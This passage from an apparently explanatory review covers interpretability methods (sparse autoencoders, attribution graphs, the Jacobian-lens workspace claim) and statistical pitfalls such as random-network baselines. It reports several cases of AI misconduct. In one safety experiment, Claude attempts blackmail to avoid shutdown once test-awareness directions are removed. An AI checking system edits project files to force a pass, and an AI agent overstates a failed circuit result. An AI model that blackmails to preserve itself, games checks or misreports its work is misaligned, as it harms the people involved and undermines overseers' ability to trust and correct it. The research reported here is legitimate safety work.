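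Jørgensen and Hansen's comparison also favours SAEs in two ways. They kept only the concepts for which the SAE had a good latent, whereas *AxBench* tested whether SAEs could steer towards given concepts. They also chose the best steering strength for each latent separately, which they say *AxBench* did not do. So some latents steer well, but a user who wants a particular concept may not find a latent for it.

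One finding is more favourable to SAEs than the headline result. The selection method included a check of how strongly a latent affected the model's output, but steering worked almost as well when latents were chosen only by how well they matched the tags. For these latents, a label based on when the latent was active also described what it did when its activation was increased, which supports a stronger sense of "detector" than correlation alone does. But this success depended on tags that people had supplied, so it is little evidence of whether SAEs can find unexpected concepts.

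Anthropic still used SAEs for that purpose in 2026, alongside related tools such as transcoders. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) call them valuable for studying behaviour that matters for safety. Researchers start with a conversation in which a model did something worrying and look at which latents were active. These latents may point to something more general, such as distress or awareness of being tested.

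The same update calls this unwieldy, because even a short conversation can produce thousands of active latents, many of which track only grammar or particular words. One experiment averaged the activations over a whole turn before training the SAE. In a test case, a model had wrongly answered 95 when asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's most active latents were about digits and arithmetic, while the averaged SAE's top latent was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

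A language model judge preferred the averaged latents to the ordinary ones 77% of the time as a full description of a turn. The ordinary latents were better for picking out the right turn from a set of ten (95% accuracy against 74%), because they often recorded its exact words.

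## Attribution graphs and the workspace claim, 2025–2026

In March 2025, Anthropic published a way to diagram how active latents lead to one another, which a list of them does not show. The diagram, called an *attribution graph*, traces how a model gets from one prompt to one answer. In July 2026, Anthropic made a broader claim, that a small set of internal representations holds what a language model can report and use in reasoning. Researchers still use both explanations.

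### Tracing one answer

The graphs depend on *transcoders*, which are similar to SAEs. An SAE reconstructs an activation from itself, while a transcoder predicts a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer* version, in which a latent that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.

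Substituting the transcoder for the feed-forward layers gives a *replacement model*, whose parts are easier to name than neurons. It is an imperfect copy, and one of the best chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, so that the outputs match exactly. They also hold the attention weights at their values for that prompt. The effect of one latent on another is then a simple product:

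effect = activation of the earlier latent × weight connecting the two

Suppose a latent for Texas receives 2.4 from a latent for Dallas, 1.0 from a latent for "state" and 0.6 from an error term that nobody can interpret. The error term then contributes 15% of the total of 4.0. The graph shows the largest effects as arrows leading from the words of the prompt to the answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The attribution graph showed one path from Dallas through latents for Texas to Austin, and another directly from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they checked it by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated latents for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

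Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A graph cannot show why an attention head attended where it did, because the method fixes the attention weights. It also omits latents whose inactivity affected the output. Most seriously, a replacement model can produce the right output through a different mechanism from the original model's, so researchers need to test each graph with its own interventions.

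### A graph of a known mechanism

Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported an outside test in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. It trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 Small and applied it to a task that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had partly explained in 2023. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Hanna and colleagues had found neurons that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower the scores of earlier ones.

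Goodfire drew the graph for this prompt, selected the most influential latents and measured how each affected the possible answers as the starting year changed. Many were clearly relevant. The latent that contributed most to the answer "18" was most active on later dates in passages full of dates. But its effect hardly depended on the starting year, and it favoured 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another latent affected the answer only when the starting year was 11. A third, ranked 14th of 137 for influence, favoured small numbers, which is wrong for this task.

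Goodfire concluded that the method finds relevant structure without much manual work, but that the result is less clean than the known circuit. The team could not explain why some latents' top examples suggested one role while their effects on the output suggested another. One possible reason is that the team measured each latent's effect in isolation. It also chose all the latents from a single prompt and did not remove any from GPT-2 to see what changed.

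Both descriptions may be accurate, because many narrow latents could together make the same comparison as a few broad neurons. But a researcher who had only the graph might have concluded that GPT-2 looks up special cases rather than applying the general rule that the neurons suggest. The replication supports using attribution graphs to generate hypotheses more than it supports treating them as finished explanations.

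### How the Jacobian lens works

The 2026 claim uses a different tool and covers far more of a model's behaviour. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Their *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, works like this:

1. Take the activation at one layer and position, and calculate how a tiny change to it would alter the final layer's activations at that position and every later one. The table of these rates of change is called a *Jacobian*.
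2. Average the Jacobians over many positions and 1,000 prompts. This gives one table, J, for each layer.
3. To read a new activation h, multiply it by J and apply the model's own last step, which turns a final activation into a score for every token.
4. Sort the tokens by score. The top ones are the words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say.

scores = last step (J × h)

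Averaging matters because a direction may promote a word in only one context. If a small push along a direction raises the score of "spider" at a rate of 3 in one prompt, 0 in another and 3 in a third, the average rate is 2. A direction with a rate of 6 in one unusual prompt and 0 in fifty others averages about 0.1. An older method, the *logit lens*, skips J and applies the last step directly to a middle layer, as though every layer represented information in the same way.

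Each token has its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as everything that can be made by adding together a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations. They claim that it works like the *global workspace* in a theory of the brain. In that theory, many specialised processes run separately, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought once it enters a shared space. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

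### Changing the middle step

The most direct evidence concerns steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens shows "spider". The researchers then exchange the amounts of two directions and leave the rest of the activation alone:

before: 3 × spider + 0.5 × ant + everything else

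after: 0.5 × spider + 3 × ant + everything else

(The amounts here are invented.) The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps made the expected new answer the model's first choice 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

A shared workspace should also let many processes use the same content. Swapping "France" for "China" in the same way changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 kinds of question, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Gurnee and colleagues found that failures were most common where the original concept had been weak in the J-lens. They suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or that the lens has the wrong directions for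 them.

The claim also predicts that a swap should leave some tasks unaffected. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal representations. The model then named French as the passage's language and offered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. In a broader test, removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position across many layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero, but had little effect on judging the sentiment of a text or answering multiple-choice questions.

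### Two rival explanations

The spider direction might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case swapping "spider" for "ant" would change the answer directly and would not be evidence of an intermediate step. If so, that swap should take effect at the same depth as swapping "8" for "6". In Sonnet 4.5, the spider-to-ant swap took effect about 17% earlier.

Another possibility is that many directions carry the concept equally well and the J-lens merely found some of them. To test this, the team located each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it and subtracting the average for all the concepts. They then split the result into a part inside the J-space, with roughly 10–15% of the variation, and a remainder. Over 90 questions, these were the shares of swaps that produced the new answer:

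| What the researchers swapped | New answer came first |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 60% |
| Part of the concept inside the J-space | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

The last row suggests that even the remainder acted mostly by changing the J-space in later layers. This is a stronger test than most earlier component explanations received, because it compares the proposed component with the rest of the same representation. It does not show that J-lens directions are the best possible description. Gurnee and colleagues found some SAE latents that later layers amplified even more strongly, and took this as a sign that the lens only partly captures the workspace.

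One of the paper's safety experiments is harder to interpret. Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. The researchers removed directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The model then described the situation as a test in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. The researchers concluded that recognising the test had helped to prevent blackmail. But the edit may only have stopped the model from writing those words, and what a model writes in its reasoning affects what it does next.

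### A partial replication

Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, raised that objection in one of three reviews that Anthropic invited and published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Nanda nevertheless finds the evidence for a working memory compelling. A model that answers a two-step question without writing out its steps has to keep the first result, such as "basketball", somewhere. If many later processes might need that result, it is efficient to represent it with a consistent direction.

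With an advance draft of the paper, Nanda and two junior researchers repeated many of the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B:

| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Changing the item a model says it has chosen | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying text | Moderate success |
| Prompts in other languages, prompts with typos | Replicated |
| Bands of similar layers | Present, but less clean |
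| Two-step recall | Swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate |
| Planned rhymes, arithmetic | Failed |

The two-step recall result matters most because it leaves open the rival explanation that Gurnee and colleagues had ruled out for Sonnet. "France" and "Paris" might both contain a general French component, so swapping either one would change the answer without any intermediate step. Nanda thinks the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and involved pairs of this kind. For rhymes and arithmetic, the cause may be a weaker model or a mistake in the replication. These explanations are reasonable, but confirming them would require tests with harder questions and a stronger open model.

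Nanda calls the J-lens an approximation that will miss concepts and produce false positives. It can identify only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean", and the team found these tokens in the lens's output when the model read puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Pushing activations away from them made the model less likely to recognise a pun. If English-language models have similar representations, the lens may miss them because English vocabularies lack single tokens for such phrases.

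### The workspace comparison

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, wrote another of the reviews. They see close parallels with the brain's workspace in what the J-space makes available for report, how widely the network uses it and how little it matters for routine processing. One difference they list is that the brain's workspace sustains its contents through loops between regions, which a transformer lacks within a single pass through its layers. Another is that the J-space seemed able to hold about 25 concepts, compared with three or four in human working memory.

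Their first draft also objected that Gurnee and colleagues had not shown *ignition*, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the brain's workspace. Anthropic then added an experiment that blended the vectors for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". Activations in the early layers followed the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network they were close to one country or the other. This switch appeared both with and without the J-lens. In another added test, only about six unrelated words from a list were present in the J-space at a time, so many of the 25 active directions probably describe the same few ideas.

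Dehaene and Naccache also proposed adapting tests used on human patients. In one adapted test, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with distracting words between them. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired the model's prediction only when distracting words separated the two. Dehaene and Naccache would also like to know whether the J-space represents a model's confidence and errors.

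The third review, from researchers connected with the nonprofit Eleos AI Research, separates three claims. A model may have a *set* of representations that it can report and reason with, a unified *stream* of them with shared mechanisms, or a full workspace of the kind the brain theory describes. The reviewers consider the evidence strong for the set but inconclusive for the stream. They point out that the J-lens selects directions for their influence on output, so their wide effects are not surprising. The same problem weakened the suppression test for knowledge neurons, but the J-lens directions also changed the results of intermediate steps, which the selection did not guarantee.

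Erik Hoel, a consciousness researcher whom Anthropic had not invited, made a more basic objection in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* (The Intrinsic Perspective). The lens finds what a model is disposed to say, and the theory identifies conscious information largely by whether a person can report it. If the prediction and the test both come from reports, they will always match, so the theory is either trivial or unfalsifiable. On this view, the ignition experiment shows only that a model settles on one reading of an ambiguous input.

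This is a strong objection to using the results as a test of consciousness. It is weaker against the narrower claim about intermediate steps, because the experiments testing that claim could have failed. The definition of the lens does not guarantee that adding "ant" will produce the number 6, or that a model will keep writing Spanish after a swap to "French". Hoel accepts that the property may be useful for multi-step reasoning.

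Hoel also disputes the division of the layers into early processing, workspace and output, which seems the easiest part of the account to falsify. Gurnee and colleagues' figure for Sonnet 4.5 shows three distinct blocks, but an outside analysis of several open models shows no such sharp division. Hoel reproduces that analysis with the warning that it is early and not an exact replication. Gurnee and colleagues had already conceded that the boundaries are more gradual in some models, that sampling only some of the layers exaggerates them, and that their choice of where the workspace ends was "somewhat post-hoc".

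### What could still overturn them

Both accounts faced serious tests much sooner than most of the earlier explanations. Two years passed before anyone deleted the sentiment neuron from a classifier's inputs, and three before Santurkar and colleagues reintroduced the shift into networks with batch normalisation. The workspace paper came with interventions, tests of rival explanations and a partial replication. However, Anthropic chose who wrote the three invited reviews, and outsiders cannot repeat the main experiments on Claude because its weights are not public.

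Attribution graphs would be hard to trust if transcoders trained from different random starts gave conflicting graphs for the same prompt, and interventions on the original model could not show which graph was right. The instability of SAE dictionaries makes this a real possibility. A single graph fails if changing the latents it highlights does not change the original model's answer as predicted.

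The most useful test of the workspace claim would repeat the two-step swaps on capable open models, using questions whose intermediate and final answers are not closely related. If swapping the answer still worked just as early and just as well, the case for a separate intermediate step would be much weaker outside Claude. A better account might also replace the J-space with directions that do not depend on the vocabulary and explain more of the failed swaps. If different tasks used unrelated mechanisms, only the claim about a set of accessible representations would remain.

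Further replications have begun. *JLence* rebuilds the method from scratch for four open models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights, and *jspace lenses* provides ready-made lenses for five. A LessWrong post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports a negative result in a much older and weaker model. Gurnee and colleagues studied large models and say they do not know whether small ones have a workspace, so a failure in GPT-2 would limit how widely the claim applies without contradicting their results for Claude. Testing more models should take fairly little compute, since Nanda notes that averaging over 10 prompts works almost as well as over 1,000.

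## Faults the failed explanations share, and tests that expose them

Few of the overturned explanations rested on false measurements. In most cases the measurement was sound, but the step from it to the explanation was weak:

| Claim | Inference behind it | Test that broke it | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron holds nearly all of a model's sentiment information | It predicts sentiment almost as well as all 4,096 | Deleting it from the classifier's inputs | An unusually informative neuron |
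| A BERT neuron detects one concept | Its top sentences share a theme | Top sentences from other collections | Themes within one collection |
| Each text filter detects one family of phrases | Its top phrases look alike | Scoring phrases word by word | Phrase detectors, some with several families |
| Batch normalisation works by steadying each layer's inputs | Steadier inputs came with faster training | Adding noise to the inputs | Faster training, for a disputed reason |
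| Trained image networks need pooling to tolerate distortion | Pooling absorbs small shifts | Training networks without it | Extra tolerance before training |
| Attention weights show why a model answered | The model calculates with them | Different weights, same answer | A rough guide to relevant words |
| A model uses whatever a probe can read | The probe is accurate | Probing for properties the task did not need | Readable information |
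| Tracing finds the layer that stores a fact | Edits near the average peak work | Comparing traces and edits fact by fact | A role for middle layers in recall |
| A 26-head circuit explains how GPT-2 Small picks a name | The circuit scores 87% alone | Checking it on the model's errors | A partial account of right answers |
| SAE latents are a network's true features | They are easy to name | Changing dictionary size and random start | Some useful, recurring latents |

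### Four faults

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes four faults behind failures like these. One explanation can have several of them.

*Estimation error* means the result would have been different with other data, another random start or other settings. For example, the apparent meaning of neuron 221 in BERT changed with the text used to study it. Estimation error also covers running many tests without correcting for the few that succeed by chance.

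*Misspecification* means that even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly. For example, neither way of combining Libovický's word lists could match the wider text filters.

*Non-identifiability* means that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. For example, Jain and Wallace found alternative attention weights that left many of the models' answers almost unchanged.

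The fourth fault is a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim. Joshi and colleagues call the quantity that would answer a question its *estimand*. For the claim that a model uses a property, the estimand is how the output would change if the property changed. A probe's accuracy does not measure this. Researchers made the same mistake with fact editing when they took a successful edit as evidence that the model stored the fact at the edited location.

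Better statistics can reduce estimation error, but more data of the same kind cannot help us choose between explanations that fit all of it equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore treats this second problem, non-identifiability, as the most serious of the four.

### A dead salmon and a random network

The paper takes its title from a brain-scanning study, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009). Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. Then they looked for *voxels*, the small blocks that make up a scan, whose signal differed between the photographs and the rest periods.

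Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed a common threshold for significance, a probability of 0.001. Several formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. The threshold sounds strict, but with this many tests luck alone should produce some successes:

expected false alarms = 8,064 × 0.001 ≈ 8

Neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, so false positives tend to cluster, and a total of 16 voxels is not surprising. When Bennett and colleagues applied standard corrections for the number of tests, no voxel was significant.

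In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues checked fMRI papers published in five journals in 2008 and found that between about 25% and 40% had not corrected for multiple comparisons. The study later won an Ig Nobel prize. The Scientific American blog post *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about these corrections.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with an untrained version of BERT, whose weights are random. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged each sentence's activations. In every layer, they checked whether the main directions of variation correlated with the reviewer's opinion. Several correlations were statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, and a probe also predicted the opinions better than chance.

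The correlations are an easy case because, according to the paper, they should disappear after a correction for the number of tests. An effect that is much larger than chance but no larger than in a random network is harder to deal with. A correction will not remove it, so the researcher has to compare it with the same effect in random networks.

### Saliency maps that ignored the network

Le and colleagues compared their face neuron with an untrained network in 2011. Such comparisons became well known in 2018 through work on *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the answer's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. These maps explain the role of inputs rather than components, but comparison with an untrained network can test both kinds of explanation.

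Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran two tests. In the first, they replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers, working back from the output in 17 stages, and redrew the saliency maps at each stage. In the second, they trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95% of them, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the real labels. In the paper's example, a map for a medical scan that stays the same after somebody assigns the diagnoses at random cannot be explaining the link between the scan and the diagnosis.

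Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while calculating the gradient, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that involves no trained network.

Some methods gave a mixed result because they multiply the gradient by the picture. Suppose four pixels have values of 0, 0, 5 and 5, and a random network gives gradients of 0.4, −0.7, −0.6 and 0.2:

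pixel × gradient = 0, 0, −3, 1

The blank half of the picture stays blank in the map whatever the network has learned, so the outline of the object survives. In the experiments, the pattern of positive and negative values changed almost at once, but a bird was still recognisable after several stages of randomisation, so anyone judging the maps by eye could have missed the change.

The evidence against guided backpropagation is weaker than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the task. It uses pictures of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, where only one determines the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in trained networks, and its maps looked different for a random network. When a picture contains only one object, a good map and a useless one may both outline it.

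Another test is whether the maps help people. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* describes two experiments on this. In one, saliency maps did not help people predict a model's answers to questions about pictures. In the other, they helped only slightly.

### How to test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a general procedure:

1. Analyse the trained network and record a score, such as a probe's accuracy.
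2. Make copies of the network with random weights and repeat the whole analysis on each, including training a new probe.
3. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained network.

p = (1 + copies that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + all copies)

If none of 100 random copies matches the trained network's score, p is 1 ÷ 101, or about 0.01. If 12 do, p is 13 ÷ 101, or about 0.13, and the score is weak evidence that training produced what the researcher found. As few as 20 copies can bring p below 0.05.

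The paper reports three trials, each comparing the trained BERT with 100 random copies. In the first, probes for sentiment did far better than guessing on every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not do significantly better than on the random copies at any layer. Probes, like SAEs, can pick out individual words even in a random network. In the second, probes for parts of speech did significantly better on the trained BERT than on the random copies only in the middle layers.

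A claim can pass this test, as one did in the third trial. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small language model, Pythia-160m. The random copies in this trial kept the trained model's word vectors, which alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the final layers the difference between the trained model and the random copies was clear.

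The trial also shows that the choice of what to randomise matters. Replacing all the weights with random ones tests whether training mattered, while replacing all but the word vectors tests whether the later layers added anything. Rotating a layer's axes, as Bau and colleagues did, tests whether individual neurons are special. A result can pass one of these tests and fail another, so the paper recommends that researchers state which one they used.

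An explanation can pass this test and still be wrong. Component A in the film-review network from the first section would easily beat a random copy, although the network never uses it. The test can show that a pattern comes from training, but not that the network relies on the pattern or that no other explanation fits as well.

### Why several explanations can fit

Evidence may fail to single out one explanation for two main reasons. The simpler is *underspecification*, where the evidence is too thin to separate the candidates. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine "el" in Spanish. It may respond to doctors, which would suggest a biased model, or to men, which would not. Sentences about female doctors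 or male nurses could settle this, but the training data contains none.

The other reason is *overdetermination*, in which several mechanisms are each enough to produce the behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates it with a network that has one input, either 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. To test a proposed circuit, the researcher sets everything outside it to zero:

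| Test | Whole network | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0, A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 0, B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits are perfect on the first two rows, which cover every possible input. Choosing the smallest circuit does not help, because A and B are interchangeable. Only forcing each component to 1 shows that the network uses both.

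Removing either component alone changes nothing here, although removing the components one at a time worked as a test in the film-review network. A researcher who doesn't yet know how a network works cannot be sure which intervention will expose the difference. In a large model, the backup routes may also be active only for some inputs.

The paper recommends allowing fewer kinds of explanation to address underspecification, for instance by limiting a probe's size, and using more varied interventions to address overdetermination. If several explanations still fit, the researcher should report all of them. In the two-component example, without the forcing tests, the researcher could conclude only that either component is sufficient and that the network may use one or both. The studies that found many circuits for one task suggest that such conclusions would often be appropriate.

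The paper points out that even if a network must implement one particular algorithm, anyone who wants to recover that algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out.

### Neuroscience methods on a known machine

Researchers rarely know the right explanation of a neural network, which makes it hard to judge the methods they use to find one. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording avoided this problem by applying methods from neuroscience to a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, while it started the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

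They first disabled each transistor in turn, as other researchers ablate neurons. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and disabling any of 1,565 others had no effect. Another 186 were necessary for just one game. These perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happened to need, so it would be careless to conclude from the effect of disabling one that it is a "*Donkey Kong* transistor".

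Jonas and Kording's other methods gave equally plausible results. Some transistors switched on more often when the latest pixel had a certain brightness, although they had no direct connection with brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms like those of a brain. When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some closely matched the processor's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These matches were correct, but they gave little idea of how the processor works.

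A method for finding which regions of the processor influence others identified only some connections correctly. It found that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, where the processor collects its results, but for *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a processor is very different from a brain. A processor also differs from a trained neural network, which often has backup components. They suggest that their methods would have worked better if the processor had repeated a single operation instead of starting a whole game, or if they had known to look for circuits that add. Their result is therefore better evidence against applying these methods without a specific hypothesis than against the methods themselves.

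### Saying what would count against a claim

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* makes that warning a general rule. Leavitt and Morcos argue that pictures and intuitions are a good source of ideas, but that researchers should turn them into *falsifiable* hypotheses, meaning claims that some possible result would contradict. In an example they borrow, a neuron responds to random static, but an image computed to activate it as strongly as possible may be a plain grey square. Someone who saw only the square would misunderstand the neuron. Testing a prediction about how the neuron responds to new images could expose the mistake.

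Lee and colleagues judge that newer methods based on interventions do better by this standard because they more often produce claims that an experiment could contradict. But they add that several features can seem to influence the same behaviour, and that there is no principled way to tell which is the real cause.

An experiment supports a causal claim only under certain conditions, known as *identification assumptions*. In activation patching, for example, one assumption is that the patch doesn't switch on a route the model normally leaves unused. Patching along Makelov and colleagues' misleading direction violated this assumption. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for such assumptions in ten papers, including those on the 26-head circuit and on SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. None had a section setting out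 its assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a good score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without explaining why it was enough. Only two clearly distinguished the score from the causal claim, and both were critiques of existing methods.

A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no dedicated sections. This is weak evidence, because the two people who classified the papers saw only details such as the title, venue and abstract, where no such section would appear. They also disagreed a good deal. Their agreement was 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it relied on a score instead (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Between 19 and 26 papers relied on a score instead, depending on how Lin and Liu settled the disagreements.

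The first audit is more informative, but Lin and Liu chose its ten papers deliberately and only one person classified them. They also wrongly give GPT-2 as the model in one of the ten, Bricken and colleagues' study of a one-layer transformer. The audits do not show how common the problem is in the field. Lin and Liu say their case doesn't depend on its frequency, since any causal claim needs assumptions. They want authors to list these assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusion would change if it were false. They concede that such lists could become a formality.

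Other checks require running the code. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that reads an interpretability project, reruns its experiments and tests whether the findings extend to new inputs or models. The system was tried on 20 projects by AI agents and 10 by people. It found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts had identified, and 51 that the experts had missed. The experts took 2.2 hours per project on average, while the system usually needed under half an hour for the agents' projects and about an hour for those by people.

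Many of the problems were mundane, such as missing files or code that would not run, but some affected the conclusions. One AI agent wrote that its results "strongly" supported a circuit for the name-choosing task, although the circuit's score was −4.2% of the full model's. In another project, removing the proposed circuit did 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components. A third project calculated a score on only the first 20 examples without disclosing this.

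The checking system's agreement with the experts was above 80% when it could run the experiments' code, but averaged about 45% in versions that could not. The experts were study authors, and only one assessed each project. In early trials, the system sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to, so the team restricted its access to those files.

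## How far past failures count against present explanations

Most of the explanations that later experiments refuted or narrowed looked convincing when they were new, as today's explanations do now. This similarity alone does not show that most of today's explanations will fail too.

### The argument from the record

Philosophers of science call this kind of reasoning the *pessimistic induction*. In the version described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, many past theories did well in experiments but turned out to be false, so we have no right to assume that today's successful theories are even approximately true.

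*Scientific realism* is roughly the view that successful theories are close to the truth and that the things they describe exist. Realists often argue that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, replied with counterexamples. In the 1830s and 1840s, physicists generally believed in an electrical fluid that collected on the surfaces of objects. The theory explained the attraction between opposite charges and the behavior of the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, but no such fluid exists. Laudan guessed that for every successful past theory whose central objects we still believe in, there were half a dozen successful theories whose central objects we now think don't exist.

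In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford described the *problem of unconceived alternatives*. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own, even when those theories fitted the evidence available at the time. Ruling out every known rival to a theory therefore does not show that the theory is true.

Neither philosopher was writing about neural networks, so applying their arguments to component explanations is an analogy, and apparently nobody has worked it out in print. The analogy still fits some cases well. For instance, Li and colleagues did not consider the "mine" and "yours" encoding that the Othello model turned out to use.

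Failing to find a rival explanation can count as evidence for the existing one. According to *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), scientists must have searched hard and for a long time, and the number of possible rivals must be limited. The data behind a theory can't establish that limit, because they would support a rival nobody has thought of just as well. The evidence on how many rivals exist for neural networks is discouraging. Even the tiny XOR network contained 85 perfect circuits, and Olsson and colleagues were writing about one small model when they saw no alternative to induction heads.

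### Why a list of failures gives no failure rate

This history covers only explanations that were overturned, so readers cannot use it to estimate what share of explanations fail. If researchers had proposed 1,000 component explanations since 2012, a list of the ten best-known failures could look the same whether 30 or 900 had failed.

In *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, Magnus and Callender (2004) find a related gap in the arguments on both sides of the realism debate. They illustrate it with a medical test. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and the test detects every case but also gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, about 51 will test positive, but only one of them will be ill. Nobody can interpret a positive result without knowing the disease's *base rate*, or how common it is.

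The same arithmetic applies to explanations of networks. Let r be the share of all proposed explanations that are right, and q the chance that a wrong one passes the usual tests. If right ones always pass, then

chance that an explanation that passes is right = r ÷ (r + (1 − r) × q)

With q at 0.2, the chance is 83% if half of all proposed explanations are right, but only 36% if a tenth are. Better tests can make up for a low base rate. If q falls to 0.02, the chance rises to 85% even when only a tenth are right. (These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.)

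A high failure rate in the past would therefore apply to the present only if the base rate and the tests had stayed much the same. Magnus and Callender recommend giving up *wholesale* arguments about all of science and making *retail* ones about particular things instead, such as the evidence for atoms. They also quote Peter Lewis, who proposed a survey of past theories, true and false, successful and unsuccessful, and said nobody had attempted one. One obstacle is that it is hard to say how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there have been, or whether a circuit with seven groups of heads is one explanation or seven.

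Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, rejects the charge that the realists' argument commits this fallacy, because the charge assumes that theories are drawn at random from a population. That defence does little to help the pessimists, because they do generalise from a sample.

Magnus and Callender point out that infected patients eventually show symptoms, which provides a separate check on a medical test, but that there is no similar check on whether a theory is true. Interpretability researchers, unlike physicists, can create one by building networks whose mechanism they already know, or planting known patterns in the data, and counting how often a method supports a wrong explanation. Koo and Eddy did something like this with DNA motifs, and Korznikov and colleagues with artificial features. Such experiments help to estimate q, but not r for a large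 language model, and a method may do better on a small artificial case than on a real one.

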